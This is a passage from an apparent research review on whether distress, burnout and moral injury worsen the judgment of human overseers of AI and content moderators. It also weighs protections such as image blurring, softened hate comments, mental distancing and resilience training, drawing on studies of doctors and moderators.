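Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the example, planting errors in 5% of proposals and paying $10 per catch would make a careful check worth its $0.50 of effort, however reliable the AI became. The planted errors would have to look like the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers could learn to recognise them and approve everything else unread.

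## Do distress, burnout and moral injury make people worse judges?

A reviewer with good reason to look for errors may still be too unwell to find them. Depressed people often struggle to concentrate, and intrusive memories can distract someone with PTSD. Most research on whether such conditions lead to wrong decisions has been on doctors and on patients taking psychological tests. Neither group oversees AI, but researchers have measured both their performance and their mental health.

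### Six possible routes

Psychological harm could affect an overseer's decisions in at least six ways. Some would lower sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones. Others would shift the criterion, a measure of how reluctant the overseer is to reject proposals.

| Route | What would happen | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker attention and memory | The overseer overlooks details or forgets a rule | Lower sensitivity |
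| Emotional numbing | Serious cases seem unremarkable | Higher criterion; also lower sensitivity if feelings were part of the evidence |
| Over-alertness | Harmless cases look dangerous | Lower criterion, so more false alarms |
| Cynicism | The overseer reads less, or notices a problem and lets it pass | Lower sensitivity from reading less; higher criterion from letting problems pass |
| Avoiding hard cases | The overseer skips them or hands them to someone else | No change on the cases the overseer still decides, but colleagues get a harder mix |
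| Loss of experienced staff | Newcomers replace people who quit | Lower sensitivity for the team, though nobody in it has got worse |

These effects can hide one another. PTSD can involve both numbness and constant alertness, which push the criterion in opposite directions. Over-alertness could also look like an improvement in a study that counts only missed errors. If the criterion of an overseer with a d′ of 2 falls from 1 to 0.5, the overseer catches 69% of wrong proposals instead of 50%, but rejects 6.7% of the right ones instead of 2.3%.

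### Attention and memory

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d or the very similar Hedges' g. Both divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. Neither is the same as d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. A d of −0.5 means that the average patient does worse than about 69% of the comparison group, though about 31% of patients still do better than that group's average.

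*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis of Neurocognitive Functioning in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Scott, Matt and colleagues, 2015) pooled 60 studies with 4,108 participants and found that people with PTSD did worse on tests of attention, memory and speed. *Impaired episodic memory in PTSD patients* covers 47 studies of memory for events and newly learned material. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin, Domellöf and colleagues, 2022) compared 730 patients with 649 healthy people across 17 studies. *Cognitive remission*, an article on treating depression, cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies that all used the same set of tests.

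| Condition | Ability tested | Difference from comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Learning verbal material | −0.62 | Scott and colleagues |
| PTSD | Processing speed | −0.59 | Scott and colleagues |
| PTSD | Attention and working memory | −0.50 | Scott and colleagues |
| PTSD | Episodic memory | −0.50 | *Impaired episodic memory in PTSD patients* |
| Clinical burnout | Episodic memory | −0.36 | Gavelin and colleagues |
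| Clinical burnout | Short-term and working memory | −0.36 | Gavelin and colleagues |
| Depression | Attention, memory and executive functions | −0.34 to −0.65 | *Cognitive remission* |

Some of the gap for PTSD may come from trauma itself. Patients' memory deficit was 0.60 relative to people with no trauma, but 0.42 relative to people who had experienced trauma without developing PTSD. In *How Psychological Trauma Affects Cognitive Functions*, Velotti, Rogier and colleagues (2026) also report weaker attention in people exposed to trauma. That result comes from only two studies with 207 participants, and the team rated 41% of all the studies in its review as poor quality.

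Overseers who are still at work probably have smaller deficits than these. Scott and colleagues found larger gaps among people seeking treatment than in the general community. The same seems to be true of burnout. In *Cognitive performance in both clinical and non-clinical burnout*, patients and people with milder burnout both complained of cognitive problems, but only the patients did worse on tests, and their impairment was relatively mild. *Burnout and Cognitive Performance* describes one study that found no relationship between burnout and test performance in psychiatric nurses, and another in which employees with high burnout had better verbal working memory than their colleagues.

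Poor concentration could also come before the illness. In *High executive functioning is associated with reduced posttraumatic stress after trauma exposure*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2023) studied 1,373 US Marines and Navy personnel. Those with better executive functions, such as planning and holding back automatic responses, had less post-traumatic stress after trauma. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* suggests that people who struggle to stay focused burn out more easily, and that burnout then makes focusing harder.

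With an attention deficit of half a standard deviation, a reviewer who used to catch 15 of 20 errors might catch a little over 14 at the same false alarm rate. This estimate assumes that d′ varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5 and has a correlation of 0.4 with attention scores, both of which are guesses. The deficit would then lower d′ by about 0.1, in this case from 2.73 to about 2.63. The loss would be larger if the job depended heavily on memory, for instance if the reviewer had to compare a proposal with something from an hour ago.

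Little research relates objective cognitive tests to performance at work, and *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* found only one earlier study that did. The paper also cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 16 studies in which exhausted employees scored lower on objective measures of performance. But those measures included customer satisfaction and helpfulness beyond one's duties, which can decline without someone becoming worse at spotting errors.

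### Burned-out doctors

Doctors also make many decisions under time pressure, and missing something can badly hurt a patient. The largest meta-analysis here, *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), pooled 170 observational studies with 239,246 doctors (HealthDay News, 2022). Burned-out doctors had about twice the odds of a patient safety incident (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.45, as reported in *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts*). If 10% of other doctors had an incident in some period, about 18.5% of burned-out doctors would.

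*Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, also found a relationship between burnout and patient safety, with a "probability of superiority" of 66.4% (50% would mean no difference between the groups).

In much of this research, doctors report both their own burnout and their own errors. *The relationship between resident burnout and safety-related and acceptability-related quality of healthcare*, a review of studies of doctors in training, found moderate evidence of a link between burnout and safety, based on errors and poor care that the doctors noticed in their own work. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a review of earlier reviews, mentions two that found a link between burnout and self-perceived errors, but not between burnout and errors found by auditing patients' charts.

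*Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* (Mangory, Ali and colleagues, 2021) includes only studies with observed outcomes. Of the 11 studies, four showed a clear link with burnout, six showed none, and one had mixed results.

| Who | What researchers observed | Link with burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric residents, United States | Errors in ordering medicines | None |
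| First-year residents, United States | Prescription errors | Fewer errors with high burnout |
| Intensive care staff, France | Medical errors and harm from treatment | None |
| Intensive care staff, Switzerland | Standardised death rate; length of stay | More deaths with exhaustion; no link with length of stay |
| GPs, Denmark | Hospital admissions that a GP could potentially have prevented | More admissions |
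| GPs, Denmark | Patients switching to another GP | More switching |
| Primary care doctors, Israel | Referrals for tests and to specialists | More referrals |
| GPs, Netherlands | Communication in filmed consultations | Mixed |
| GPs, Denmark | Prostate cancer tests in healthy men | None |
| GPs, Spain | Sick leave prescribed | None |
| Primary care doctors, United States | Antibiotics for respiratory infections | None |

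Only the first three studies counted errors directly, and none of them found more errors among burned-out staff. The other outcomes are harder to interpret, because a patient may switch doctors over rudeness and a referral can be the right decision.

The negative results don't show that burnout is harmless either. The study of first-year residents had only 54 participants. Mangory and colleagues noticed that studies with finer scales of burnout tended to find a link, while those that only divided doctors into "burned out" and "not burned out" mostly didn't. Dividing doctors this way loses information. The usual cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because it comes from labelling the top third of workers' scores as high.

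Depression predicted observed errors better than burnout did. Depressed paediatric residents made about six times as many medication errors as other residents. In the French intensive care units, staff with more symptoms of depression also made more errors, probably because depression impairs attention and memory even in people who keep working. Studies that measure only burnout may partly be detecting the effects of depression.

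But depression doesn't explain the whole link between burnout and self-reported errors. In a survey of nearly 8,000 surgeons described in *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts*, burnout and depression each independently predicted a recent major error, with odds ratios of 2.02 and 2.22. In the two studies of observed errors, burnout was not significantly linked to errors.

### Other routes in medicine

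In the Danish study of prostate cancer tests, GPs with high anxiety or strong worries about bad outcomes ordered more tests, which may be a sign of over-alertness. Burned-out GPs didn't order more. An anxious overseer might similarly reject more proposals without getting better at finding the wrong ones.

The Israeli doctors who referred more patients may have been avoiding hard cases. However, whether a doctor specialized in family medicine mattered more for referrals to specialists than burnout did. If overseers avoid difficult cases by passing them to a colleague, their own miss rate could fall while the colleague's rises.

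There is less evidence that emotional numbing makes people worse judges. In the three studies that tested for a link, doctors with lower empathy did not prescribe sick leave, prostate tests or antibiotics differently. But low empathy isn't the same as numbness, and these decisions depend much less on feelings than judging whether a video is cruel does.

The evidence on cynicism is mixed. Among the surgeons, each extra point on a 33-point scale of cynicism and detachment was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of reporting an error, while each extra point on a 54-point scale of exhaustion was associated with a 5% higher likelihood. In the Swiss intensive care units, exhaustion predicted deaths but cynicism did not.

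Losing experienced staff could matter more than any of these. *Associations between burnout and career disengagement factors among general practitioners* surveyed 351 GPs in England and found that a third had a moderate to high intention of leaving patient care within five years. Some of them may stay, but departures could have a large effect on a team. In a team of ten reviewers who each catch 75% of errors, replacing three with people who catch 50% would lower the team's catch rate to 67.5%. This drop is about twice the loss in the earlier example of weaker attention, and it would happen even if everyone who stayed were healthy.

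Burnout could also explain only a limited share of errors. Suppose a quarter of overseers are burned out and burnout doubles their miss rate. Burnout would then account for a fifth of all misses. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so nothing could have doubled their miss rate.

### Does moral injury lead to burnout?

Moral injury might affect decisions indirectly, by causing burnout. *Morally Distressing Experiences, Moral Injury, and Burnout in Florida Healthcare Providers* (Dale, Cuffe and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 265 health workers monthly for four months during the Covid-19 pandemic. The workers reported whether they had acted against their own morals or seen others do wrong, and how much it troubled them.

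Moral injury from people's own actions statistically predicted burnout, as did depression, the pandemic's impact on their work, and a lack of support from leaders. This kind of moral injury is the most relevant to approvers, who would feel guilty about something they had approved themselves. But people answered the questions about moral injury and burnout in the same surveys, so we can't tell which came first. Only 27 of the 265 participants reported a moral injury from their own actions at the start, and only 135 participants remained by the fourth month.

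*The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing* (Thibodeau, Nash and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 papers and concluded that moral injury is associated with worse mental health and professional wellbeing, including burnout. However, only two of the studies followed people over time. Dale and colleagues describe a study of 109 health workers in which moral injury was correlated with both burnout and secondary traumatic stress, but only secondary traumatic stress predicted moral injury when the researchers analysed the two together.

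Beadle, Walecka and colleagues (2024), in *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury*, write that moral injury can lead to burnout, poorer patient care and difficulty keeping staff. They take this claim from earlier work; their own review covers interviews and open-ended surveys about what causes moral injury. Guilt plausibly wears people down, so moral injury may cause burnout. But that burnout would lead to worse decisions only if burnout impairs judgment, and the evidence for this from observed errors is weak.

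### Three other explanations

Something else could be causing both doctors' burnout and their errors. The most obvious candidate is workload, which can wear people out and leave them too little time to be careful. Surgeons who reported an error worked 63.5 hours a week on average, compared with 58.9 for the others. Having 8% more hours in which to make mistakes can't explain a doubling of the odds, but hours are a crude measure of workload. *Digital health interventions for reducing occupational burnout in nurses* cites a finding that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher mortality within 30 days, and notes that staffing also affects burnout. *Influence of Workload on Primary Care Nurses' Health and Burnout, Patients' Safety* also links overload with burnout, illness and less safe care.

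If an overseer has only 20 seconds per decision, time pressure could cause both burnout and missed errors, without the burnout causing any of the misses. In that case, therapy might help the overseer but wouldn't improve the decisions, whereas a lower quota could do both.

Errors could also cause distress, since a doctor who has hurt a patient may well feel guilty and exhausted afterwards. Dale and colleagues cite a study of 181 health professionals in North Carolina in which those who had made more medical errors in the past month had more moral injury. One way to test which comes first is to measure burnout before errors. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a study of 836 Japanese doctors that did so. Those with high exhaustion later reported errors at 2.3 times the rate of other doctors, and those with high cynicism at 2.7 times.

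This makes it less likely that the link exists only because errors cause distress, but doesn't rule it out. Doctors who often make mistakes may have burned out because of earlier ones and kept making them. This explanation can't apply in the same way to many AI overseers, because they never learn which errors they missed. It is more relevant to people who see the consequences, as drone crews do when they assess a strike.

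The Japanese doctors also reported their own errors, so their study does not rule out the third explanation, that distressed people report more errors without making more. Someone who is depressed or exhausted may dwell on small mistakes that others would forget. This would explain why the link is much clearer in surveys than in the three studies that counted errors. Mangory and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant link between burnout and safety outcomes recorded by health systems.

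However, records can be incomplete. A doctor may remember almost giving the wrong drug when nothing in the patient's chart shows it. Self-reporting also can't explain the deaths in Switzerland or the hospital admissions in Denmark, which didn't depend on what doctors said about themselves, though workload or differences between patients might.

Over-reporting probably explains much of the doubled odds, and workload some of the rest. The evidence that depression causes errors is stronger than the evidence that burnout does, because other people counted the errors and poor concentration is a known symptom of depression. But the sixfold difference among the residents came from an observational study, and some of them may have become depressed because they were struggling at work.

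### When the material changes the judge

Reviewing posts could also change what content moderators believe. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites a report in the Verge about former moderators who had come to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust after reviewing conspiracy theories. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, could explain such changes.

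To test it, Lin and colleagues recruited moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large technology firms. Most were in India and the Philippines. During a work shift, each moderator rated how interesting 16 headlines about Covid-19 were, half true and half false. They then filled in some questionnaires and rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, the original 16 and 32 new ones, on a six-point scale. Of the 239 moderators who started, 199 finished.

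Participants judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, an increase of about three percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. The paper's abstract presents the 7.1% as an increase in belief in false claims, but that figure covers true and false headlines together. Repetition raised belief in both by a similar amount.

In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion, because moderators became more willing to accept anything they had seen before but no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. On a real platform, the result could resemble a loss of sensitivity. If a moderator sees the same hoax 20 times and each true story once, the hoax gains more credibility than the true stories do.

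Distress can't explain why the moderators rated repeated and new headlines differently. The same people rated both, and the repeated ones were chosen at random, so any burnout was present for both. Exposure can therefore change someone's judgment even if it causes no psychological harm, and moderators in good mental health can still judge inaccurately. Lin and colleagues didn't measure mental health, so they couldn't test whether distress makes the effect stronger.

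They then tested a remedy in online experiments with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. When participants first saw the headlines, some rated how accurate they were and others rated how interesting they were. Repetition again made false headlines more believable to people who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy.

A second experiment at TaskUs, with 239 different moderators, had a similar result. For the 134 who rated interest first, repetition raised the accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points on the six-point scale. Rating accuracy first, as the other 105 did, lowered this effect by 0.15 points, enough to remove it. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.02 to 0.28 points, so the true benefit could be very small.

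The experiments were shorter and simpler than real moderation work. Moderators saw each repeated headline only twice, judged whether it was true rather than whether to remove it, and did both within one session. Some of the researchers also worked for TaskUs. Other research, however, supports focusing on accuracy as a remedy. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. The effect was 0.42 when people first did an unrelated task with the claims, but only 0.10 when they first judged whether the claims were true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found no effect when people focused on accuracy.

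Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days, so one accuracy rating at the start of a job wouldn't be enough. Warning people that some claims might be false made no significant difference. For headlines, the effect of repetition was only 0.17, a modest bias for any single post. It could still matter across millions of posts, or for an overseer who repeatedly reads the same false statement in AI-written summaries.

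### Measuring both in the same overseers

The studies of overseers described so far can't show whether distress makes them miss more errors, because none measured both distress and missed errors in the same people. Anthropic's experiment counted missed commands but didn't report the testers' mental health. Faas and colleagues recorded the tutors' boredom but not the bad answers they overlooked. The tests of Predator crews came closer by measuring mood and reaction time, but they didn't count missed targets. Other researchers may have measured both.

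A suitable study could follow 300 people who approve AI proposals for a living. Each month for six months, researchers would hide 40 known errors in each person's normal work and have experts check a sample of ordinary proposals. They could then calculate each person's hit rate and false alarm rate, and from those their sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The planted errors would have to be realistic, and rare enough not to make people unusually suspicious. For someone who reviews 4,000 proposals a month, 40 errors would be 1% of the total.

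The same people would fill in monthly questionnaires on depression, burnout, PTSD and moral injury, and their managers would never see the answers. The system would log their hours and how many decisions they made. Researchers would also ask them how many errors they thought they had missed, to check whether distressed people merely believe they do worse.

Two random assignments would help separate the explanations. Half the overseers would get a lower quota for part of the study. Separately, half would learn about the planted errors they had missed during the study, and the other half only at the end.

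| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Distress causes misses | People miss more after their distress rises, even when their workload stays the same |
| Workload causes both | A lower quota reduces distress and misses, and the link between them mostly disappears among people with equal workloads |
| Errors cause distress | Distress rises among people who learn about their misses, but not among those who don't |
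| Distressed people over-report | Distressed people think they missed more, but their hit rates are no lower |

With 240 planted errors per person, chance would have little effect on each overseer's hit rate. Differences between overseers would be the main limit on the study's precision. If their true hit rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a quarter of them were burned out, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap between the burned-out overseers and the rest. Comparing each person's bad months with their good months could reveal smaller effects.

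The researchers would have to keep following people who quit, or they would lose data on the worst-affected overseers. They would also have to offer help to anyone with severe symptoms, even though treatment might weaken the link they were trying to measure.

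## Do blurring, mental distancing and resilience training work?

Distress is bad for content moderators even if it doesn't make them miss errors, and employers often respond with protections aimed at the individual. Software can blur a photograph or soften an insult, moderators can imagine a barrier between themselves and the screen, and trainers can teach resilience. But a filter that hides the disturbing part of a post may also hide what the moderator needs to judge it, so accuracy and speed matter as well as wellbeing. Nearly all the tests of these protections simulated content moderation, which is comparable to AI oversight but not an example of it.

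### Blurred and grey images

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested six ways of showing images to online workers. Each worker sorted nine images into categories such as "graphic content" and "safe for general audiences". Some workers saw the original images, and some saw them with a fixed blur. Others saw strongly blurred images and could remove the blur by using a slider, clicking, or moving the mouse over the image.

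| Design | Accuracy compared with original images | Said the work would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider that changes the blur of the whole image | 4.5 points lower (not significant) | 36% |
| Each click permanently reveals a small area | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 51% |
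| Hovering reveals a small area temporarily | About the same | 18% |

The designs didn't differ significantly in how long the task took. People with the slider reported a more positive mood than those who saw the originals, and people who hovered expected less emotional exhaustion. Negative mood was about the same in every group.

The loss of accuracy under a strong fixed blur is large and credible. The benefits to wellbeing are less certain because, judging by the percentages, only about 30 to 38 people tried each design. Participants also answered the exhaustion questions by imagining the work as their job, after a task that took about 14 minutes.

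In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested filters on working moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks and filtered ones for the next two. Positive mood rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale and fell among the 37 who switched to blur, but negative mood didn't change significantly in either group. No group reviewed unfiltered images for all four weeks, so other changes at work could have affected the results.

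According to Das and colleagues, moderators who saw images in grey still flagged the most violent ones effectively. Later papers differ on whether blurring reduces accuracy. Das and colleagues cite the Google study as evidence that it does, while Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *HateBuffer* that neither filter harmed performance.

*No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites less encouraging results from the same research group. The researchers showed 309 online participants 32 images, most of them disturbing, and randomly assigned each person to see them in their original form, in grey or blurred. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three conditions. Participants then read an article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither filter reduced these intrusive memories.

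In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to see the images. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur, and their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. Half of those who chose the originals said they wanted to judge the images accurately.

The filters didn't seem to reduce accuracy either. In the first experiment, all three groups recognised about 13.5 of 14 clear violations on average. But the researchers had picked images that people could still identify when blurred, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. A moderator who has to decide whether a dark patch is blood or mud might do much worse.

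### Why the results differ

None of the studies found that blur or greyscale significantly reduced negative mood. Their results differ on positive mood, which the questionnaires measure with words such as "alert", "determined" and "attentive". Someone who uses a slider may feel more absorbed in the task without being less upset by the images.

Control over the blur could explain some of the remaining difference. Das and colleagues let people adjust each image, while participants in the choice experiment had to pick one format for all 32. But Das and colleagues report that the Google moderators could also see the original image by hovering over it, and the blur still irritated them. People in the clicking group also had control, yet they expected the most exhaustion. So control probably helps only when it takes little effort, and a moderator with a quota and hundreds of images has to make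 that effort far more often than a volunteer with nine images.

People may also imagine what they can't see. In the experiment with 309 participants, those who saw blurred images reported putting "a lot" of effort into imagining the missing details. For example, a viewer may picture a corpse when the blurred shape on a road is a sleeping man. The blur group also had somewhat more intrusive memories than the group that saw the original images, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody has tested whether this imagining causes distress, but if it does, adjustable blur has an advantage because people can check what the shape is.

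Expectations could also matter. The Google moderators could compare the filtered images with two weeks of ordinary ones, and may have been pleased that their employer was trying to help. People who saw only one format couldn't make that comparison.

An adjustable blur seems worth offering because it didn't clearly reduce accuracy or speed, but employers shouldn't assume that it prevents distress. A strong fixed blur is a bad idea for anyone whose decisions matter.

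### Softened insults

Text can't be blurred in the same way, because the harm comes from its meaning. HateBuffer, the software that Park and colleagues tested, hides the group that a comment attacks and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones written by a language model. In one example, a country's "downfall" becomes its "embarrassing moment". The full version also lets moderators click to see the original words.

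Eighty people in four equal groups judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. They rated their feelings before and after on a scale from −24 to +24, where a higher score means feeling better.

| Version | Fall in mood | Hateful comments deleted | Acceptable comments deleted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 10.1 points | 62% | About 4% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 8.0 points | 54% | About 4% | 18 minutes |
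| Insults softened | 10.2 points | 67% | About 7% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.7 points | 71% | About 13% | 25 minutes |

Mood and fatigue after the task didn't differ significantly between the groups. With only 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but two of the three modified versions showed no sign of one. People who saw comments modified by the software did rate the hateful ones as less severe.

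Park and colleagues write that HateBuffer slightly increased the share of hateful comments that people caught. But their accuracy figures imply that people with the full version also deleted more acceptable comments than people who saw the original comments. Calculated from the group averages, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 compared with 2.1, and their criterion (c) was about 0.3 compared with 0.7, so they were readier to delete but no better at telling hateful comments from acceptable ones. These differences could be due to chance, since neither accuracy nor the share of hateful comments caught differed significantly between the groups.

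The extra time is a clearer drawback. Softened comments took about 40% longer to judge, perhaps because people had to work out what the writer had originally said. At that rate, 1,000 comments would take more than four hours instead of three. A moderator whose quota stayed the same would have to rush or work longer.

### Cartoon filters and pleasant videos

*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested six protections on 280 online workers. Each worker watched ten short videos of car crashes, with no injured people visible, and answered three questions about each, such as how many cars were involved. They rated ten negative emotions before and after the task.

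| Protection | Negative emotions that rose significantly, of 10 | Correct answers, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Motivational videos | 6 | 22.9 |
| Pleasant videos between the crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon filter | 0 | 13.2 |

The cartoon filter seems to protect wellbeing best, but it reduced accuracy by far the most. People who used it got 44% of the answers right, compared with 75% for those with no protection. They may have been less upset because they couldn't see what had happened.

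Pleasant videos, such as landscapes and baby animals, had little effect on accuracy. The last one came after the final crash and just before the workers rated their emotions again, so it could have cheered them up briefly without protecting them from anything they saw earlier. In interviews, people who tried this method also said it slowed the work down.

The counts of emotions come from a separate test in each group of 40. An emotion might rise just enough to count in one group and fall just short in another, even if the two groups hardly differ. So the difference between six emotions and five is meaningless, though six versus zero is more suggestive.

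The motivational text told workers that their efforts would reduce accidents and make the world safer. Guilt and hostility rose in the group that read it, but did not rise significantly in the group with no protection. Reminding people how much is at stake might make disturbing work harder to bear, but one experiment with these weaknesses can't establish that.

Lee and colleagues also had nine people use the pleasant videos and the cartoon filter over three days. Three weeks later, they reported no significant changes in their daily lives or emotions. This is mildly reassuring about side effects but gives no reason to expect a lasting benefit.

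### When baby animals made things worse

Pleasant images may harm experienced moderators. In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022), 387 people, nearly all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators, judged offensive text posts for about 45 minutes. After every 20 posts they got a 30-second break, during which the screen showed "Take a break!", either alone or with a picture of a baby animal or a beautiful landscape.

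Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures of baby animals or landscapes reported more fatigue and emotional distress than those who saw only the words. Fatigue was almost half a standard deviation higher. Distress was 0.64 standard deviations higher with baby animals and 0.77 higher with landscapes. The pictures made no significant difference to less experienced people.

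Cook and colleagues suggest that a kitten may remind long-serving moderators of the innocence they are trying to protect, and of a task that never ends. The contrast between the pictures and the posts may also be jarring. An empty break may simply be more restful, though that doesn't fit well with the lack of an effect among newer moderators. They measured none of these explanations.

The result is also shaky. Because of an error in the survey, participants picked one of three links instead of being randomly assigned to a condition. They filled in the questionnaires only after the task, so we can't tell whether the experienced moderators who saw pictures were already more tired or distressed before it. Cook and colleagues write that the pictures increased stress among experienced moderators, but the differences in stress between the three conditions weren't statistically significant.

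Banning pictures of kittens on this evidence would be a mistake, but employers have no good reason to add them to breaks either. Nobody knows how the pictures affect accuracy or speed, which Cook and colleagues didn't set out to test.

### Imagining bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists who handle traumatic images advise them to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this with 202 online participants. They told about half the participants to imagine a very thick pane while judging 32 images, and reminded them three times.

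Imagining the glass had no significant effect on mood or anxiety. The number of intrusive memories in the next five minutes was about the same, averaging 9.4 for people who imagined the glass and 9.9 for those who didn't. But among the 148 people who had at least one such memory and rated it, those who had imagined the glass found their memories less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive. Their vividness ratings averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 for the others.

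McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators, but "no evidence of protection" is a little too strong. The differences in vividness and unwantedness would remain significant after correcting for testing eight such ratings, and the other ratings pointed in the same direction. Some of the benefit could have come from the reminders, which gave the glass group short pauses that the others didn't get. A moderator who likes the technique has little reason to stop using it, but an employer shouldn't count it as a safety measure.

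The experiment is also weak evidence about mental distancing in general. McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which distancing reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation. Those studies used methods such as recalling an upsetting event from an outsider's point of view. Imagining glass didn't make people feel significantly further from the images, perhaps because they were already viewing them through a screen. Picturing the scene moving away might work better.

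None of these studies tested whether mental distancing changes moderators' decisions. Like emotional numbing, it could make a moderator more willing to leave a cruel post online.

### Feeling protected

People's opinions of these tools don't reliably show whether the tools work. Three-quarters of the people who saw softened insults agreed that the softening had protected their mental wellbeing, yet their mood fell as much as that of people who saw the originals. In the experiment where people chose an image format, 68% of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less disturbing or less powerful, but their mood and anxiety had worsened about as much as other people's.

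Anxiety rose by 6.2 points, on a scale from 6 to 24, among the 40 people who found the bulletproof glass helpful, and by 3.7 points among the 60 who didn't. The glass probably didn't cause the difference. People who are more sensitive to such images may be keener to believe that something is helping them.

A company that asks moderators whether they like a filter may therefore hear that it works when it doesn't. But mood questionnaires can also miss benefits. Some HateBuffer users said it kept them from absorbing the prejudices in the comments, and one person who had read unmodified comments began to wonder whether the baseball players attacked in them had done something wrong. This worry is reasonable, because repetition can make false claims more believable to moderators. No one has tested whether hiding the target of a comment prevents this effect.

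### Resilience training and support

Resilience programmes try to prepare people for distressing work and help them recover from it. McDonough and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Steiger and colleagues that followed moderators through a three-month programme at work. Their burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same. Their resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly but remained in the normal range.

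What the stable scores mean depends on what would have happened without the programme. It may have prevented a rise in burnout if burnout normally rises over three months of moderation, or it may have done nothing if burnout normally stays the same. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a similar group of moderators who didn't get the training, or who got it later. A before-and-after comparison can't do this, even if the study runs for 18 months instead of three.

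Average scores can also look stable because the worst-affected people quit. Suppose 100 moderators start with an average burnout score of 22, and the ten worst-affected, who average 35, leave during the programme. The 90 who remain started with an average of about 20.6. If each of them gets 1.4 points worse, their average rises to about 22. Comparing all 100 at the start with the 90 at the end would then show no change, even though everyone who stayed got worse.

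This matters especially when the employer runs the study, because a company can accurately report that its moderators' scores didn't rise and still have no evidence that its training works.

Cook and colleagues recommend mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay calm attention to the present moment. They cite research in which it reduced stress and emotional exhaustion in other groups, but they didn't test it on moderators. They offered their participants a short guided meditation after the experiment as a precaution.

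Support from colleagues looks more promising. In survey research by Spence et al., it was associated with less distress among moderators, while use of wellbeing services was not. The services may still help. People often seek help when they already feel bad, so a service could help its users a little and still leave them no less distressed than other moderators. It is also uncertain whether support from colleagues reduces distress, because distressed people may withdraw from others.

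### From half an hour to years on the job

The task in the bulletproof glass experiment covered only 32 posts, which a working moderator gets through in 5 to 16 minutes at the usual pace. Moderators may do this work for whole shifts over many years, and some watch videos of abuse that no ethics committee would let researchers show to volunteers.

Most participants were also new to moderation. Only 13 of the 202 people in the bulletproof glass experiment and 11 of the 80 who tested HateBuffer had any experience of it. Cook and colleagues recruited experienced people, but most of those currently moderating did so for fewer than 20 hours a week. Anyone who expected to find the material unbearable could choose not to take part, whereas a moderator who needs the wage may not be able to avoid it.

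These differences could make a protection look either worse or better than it is. A small benefit per image might add up over thousands of images, and a mental technique might need weeks of practice. But the novelty of a filter wears off, and moving the mouse over every image may become tiresome by the second day. The short experiments also measure mood and intrusive memories within minutes. A protection could improve both without preventing PTSD a year later, or improve neither and still help someone sleep.

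The losses in accuracy are easier to generalise, because a strong blur or a cartoon filter removes the same details for everyone, though an experienced moderator may need fewer details to recognise a banned video. The Google study is the closest to real conditions, but it tested filtering for only two weeks.

None of the filters would help an overseer who checks loan decisions or code, since there is nothing disturbing to hide. Training might help them cope with boredom or time pressure, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

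## Which ways of organising the work protect both the person and the decision?

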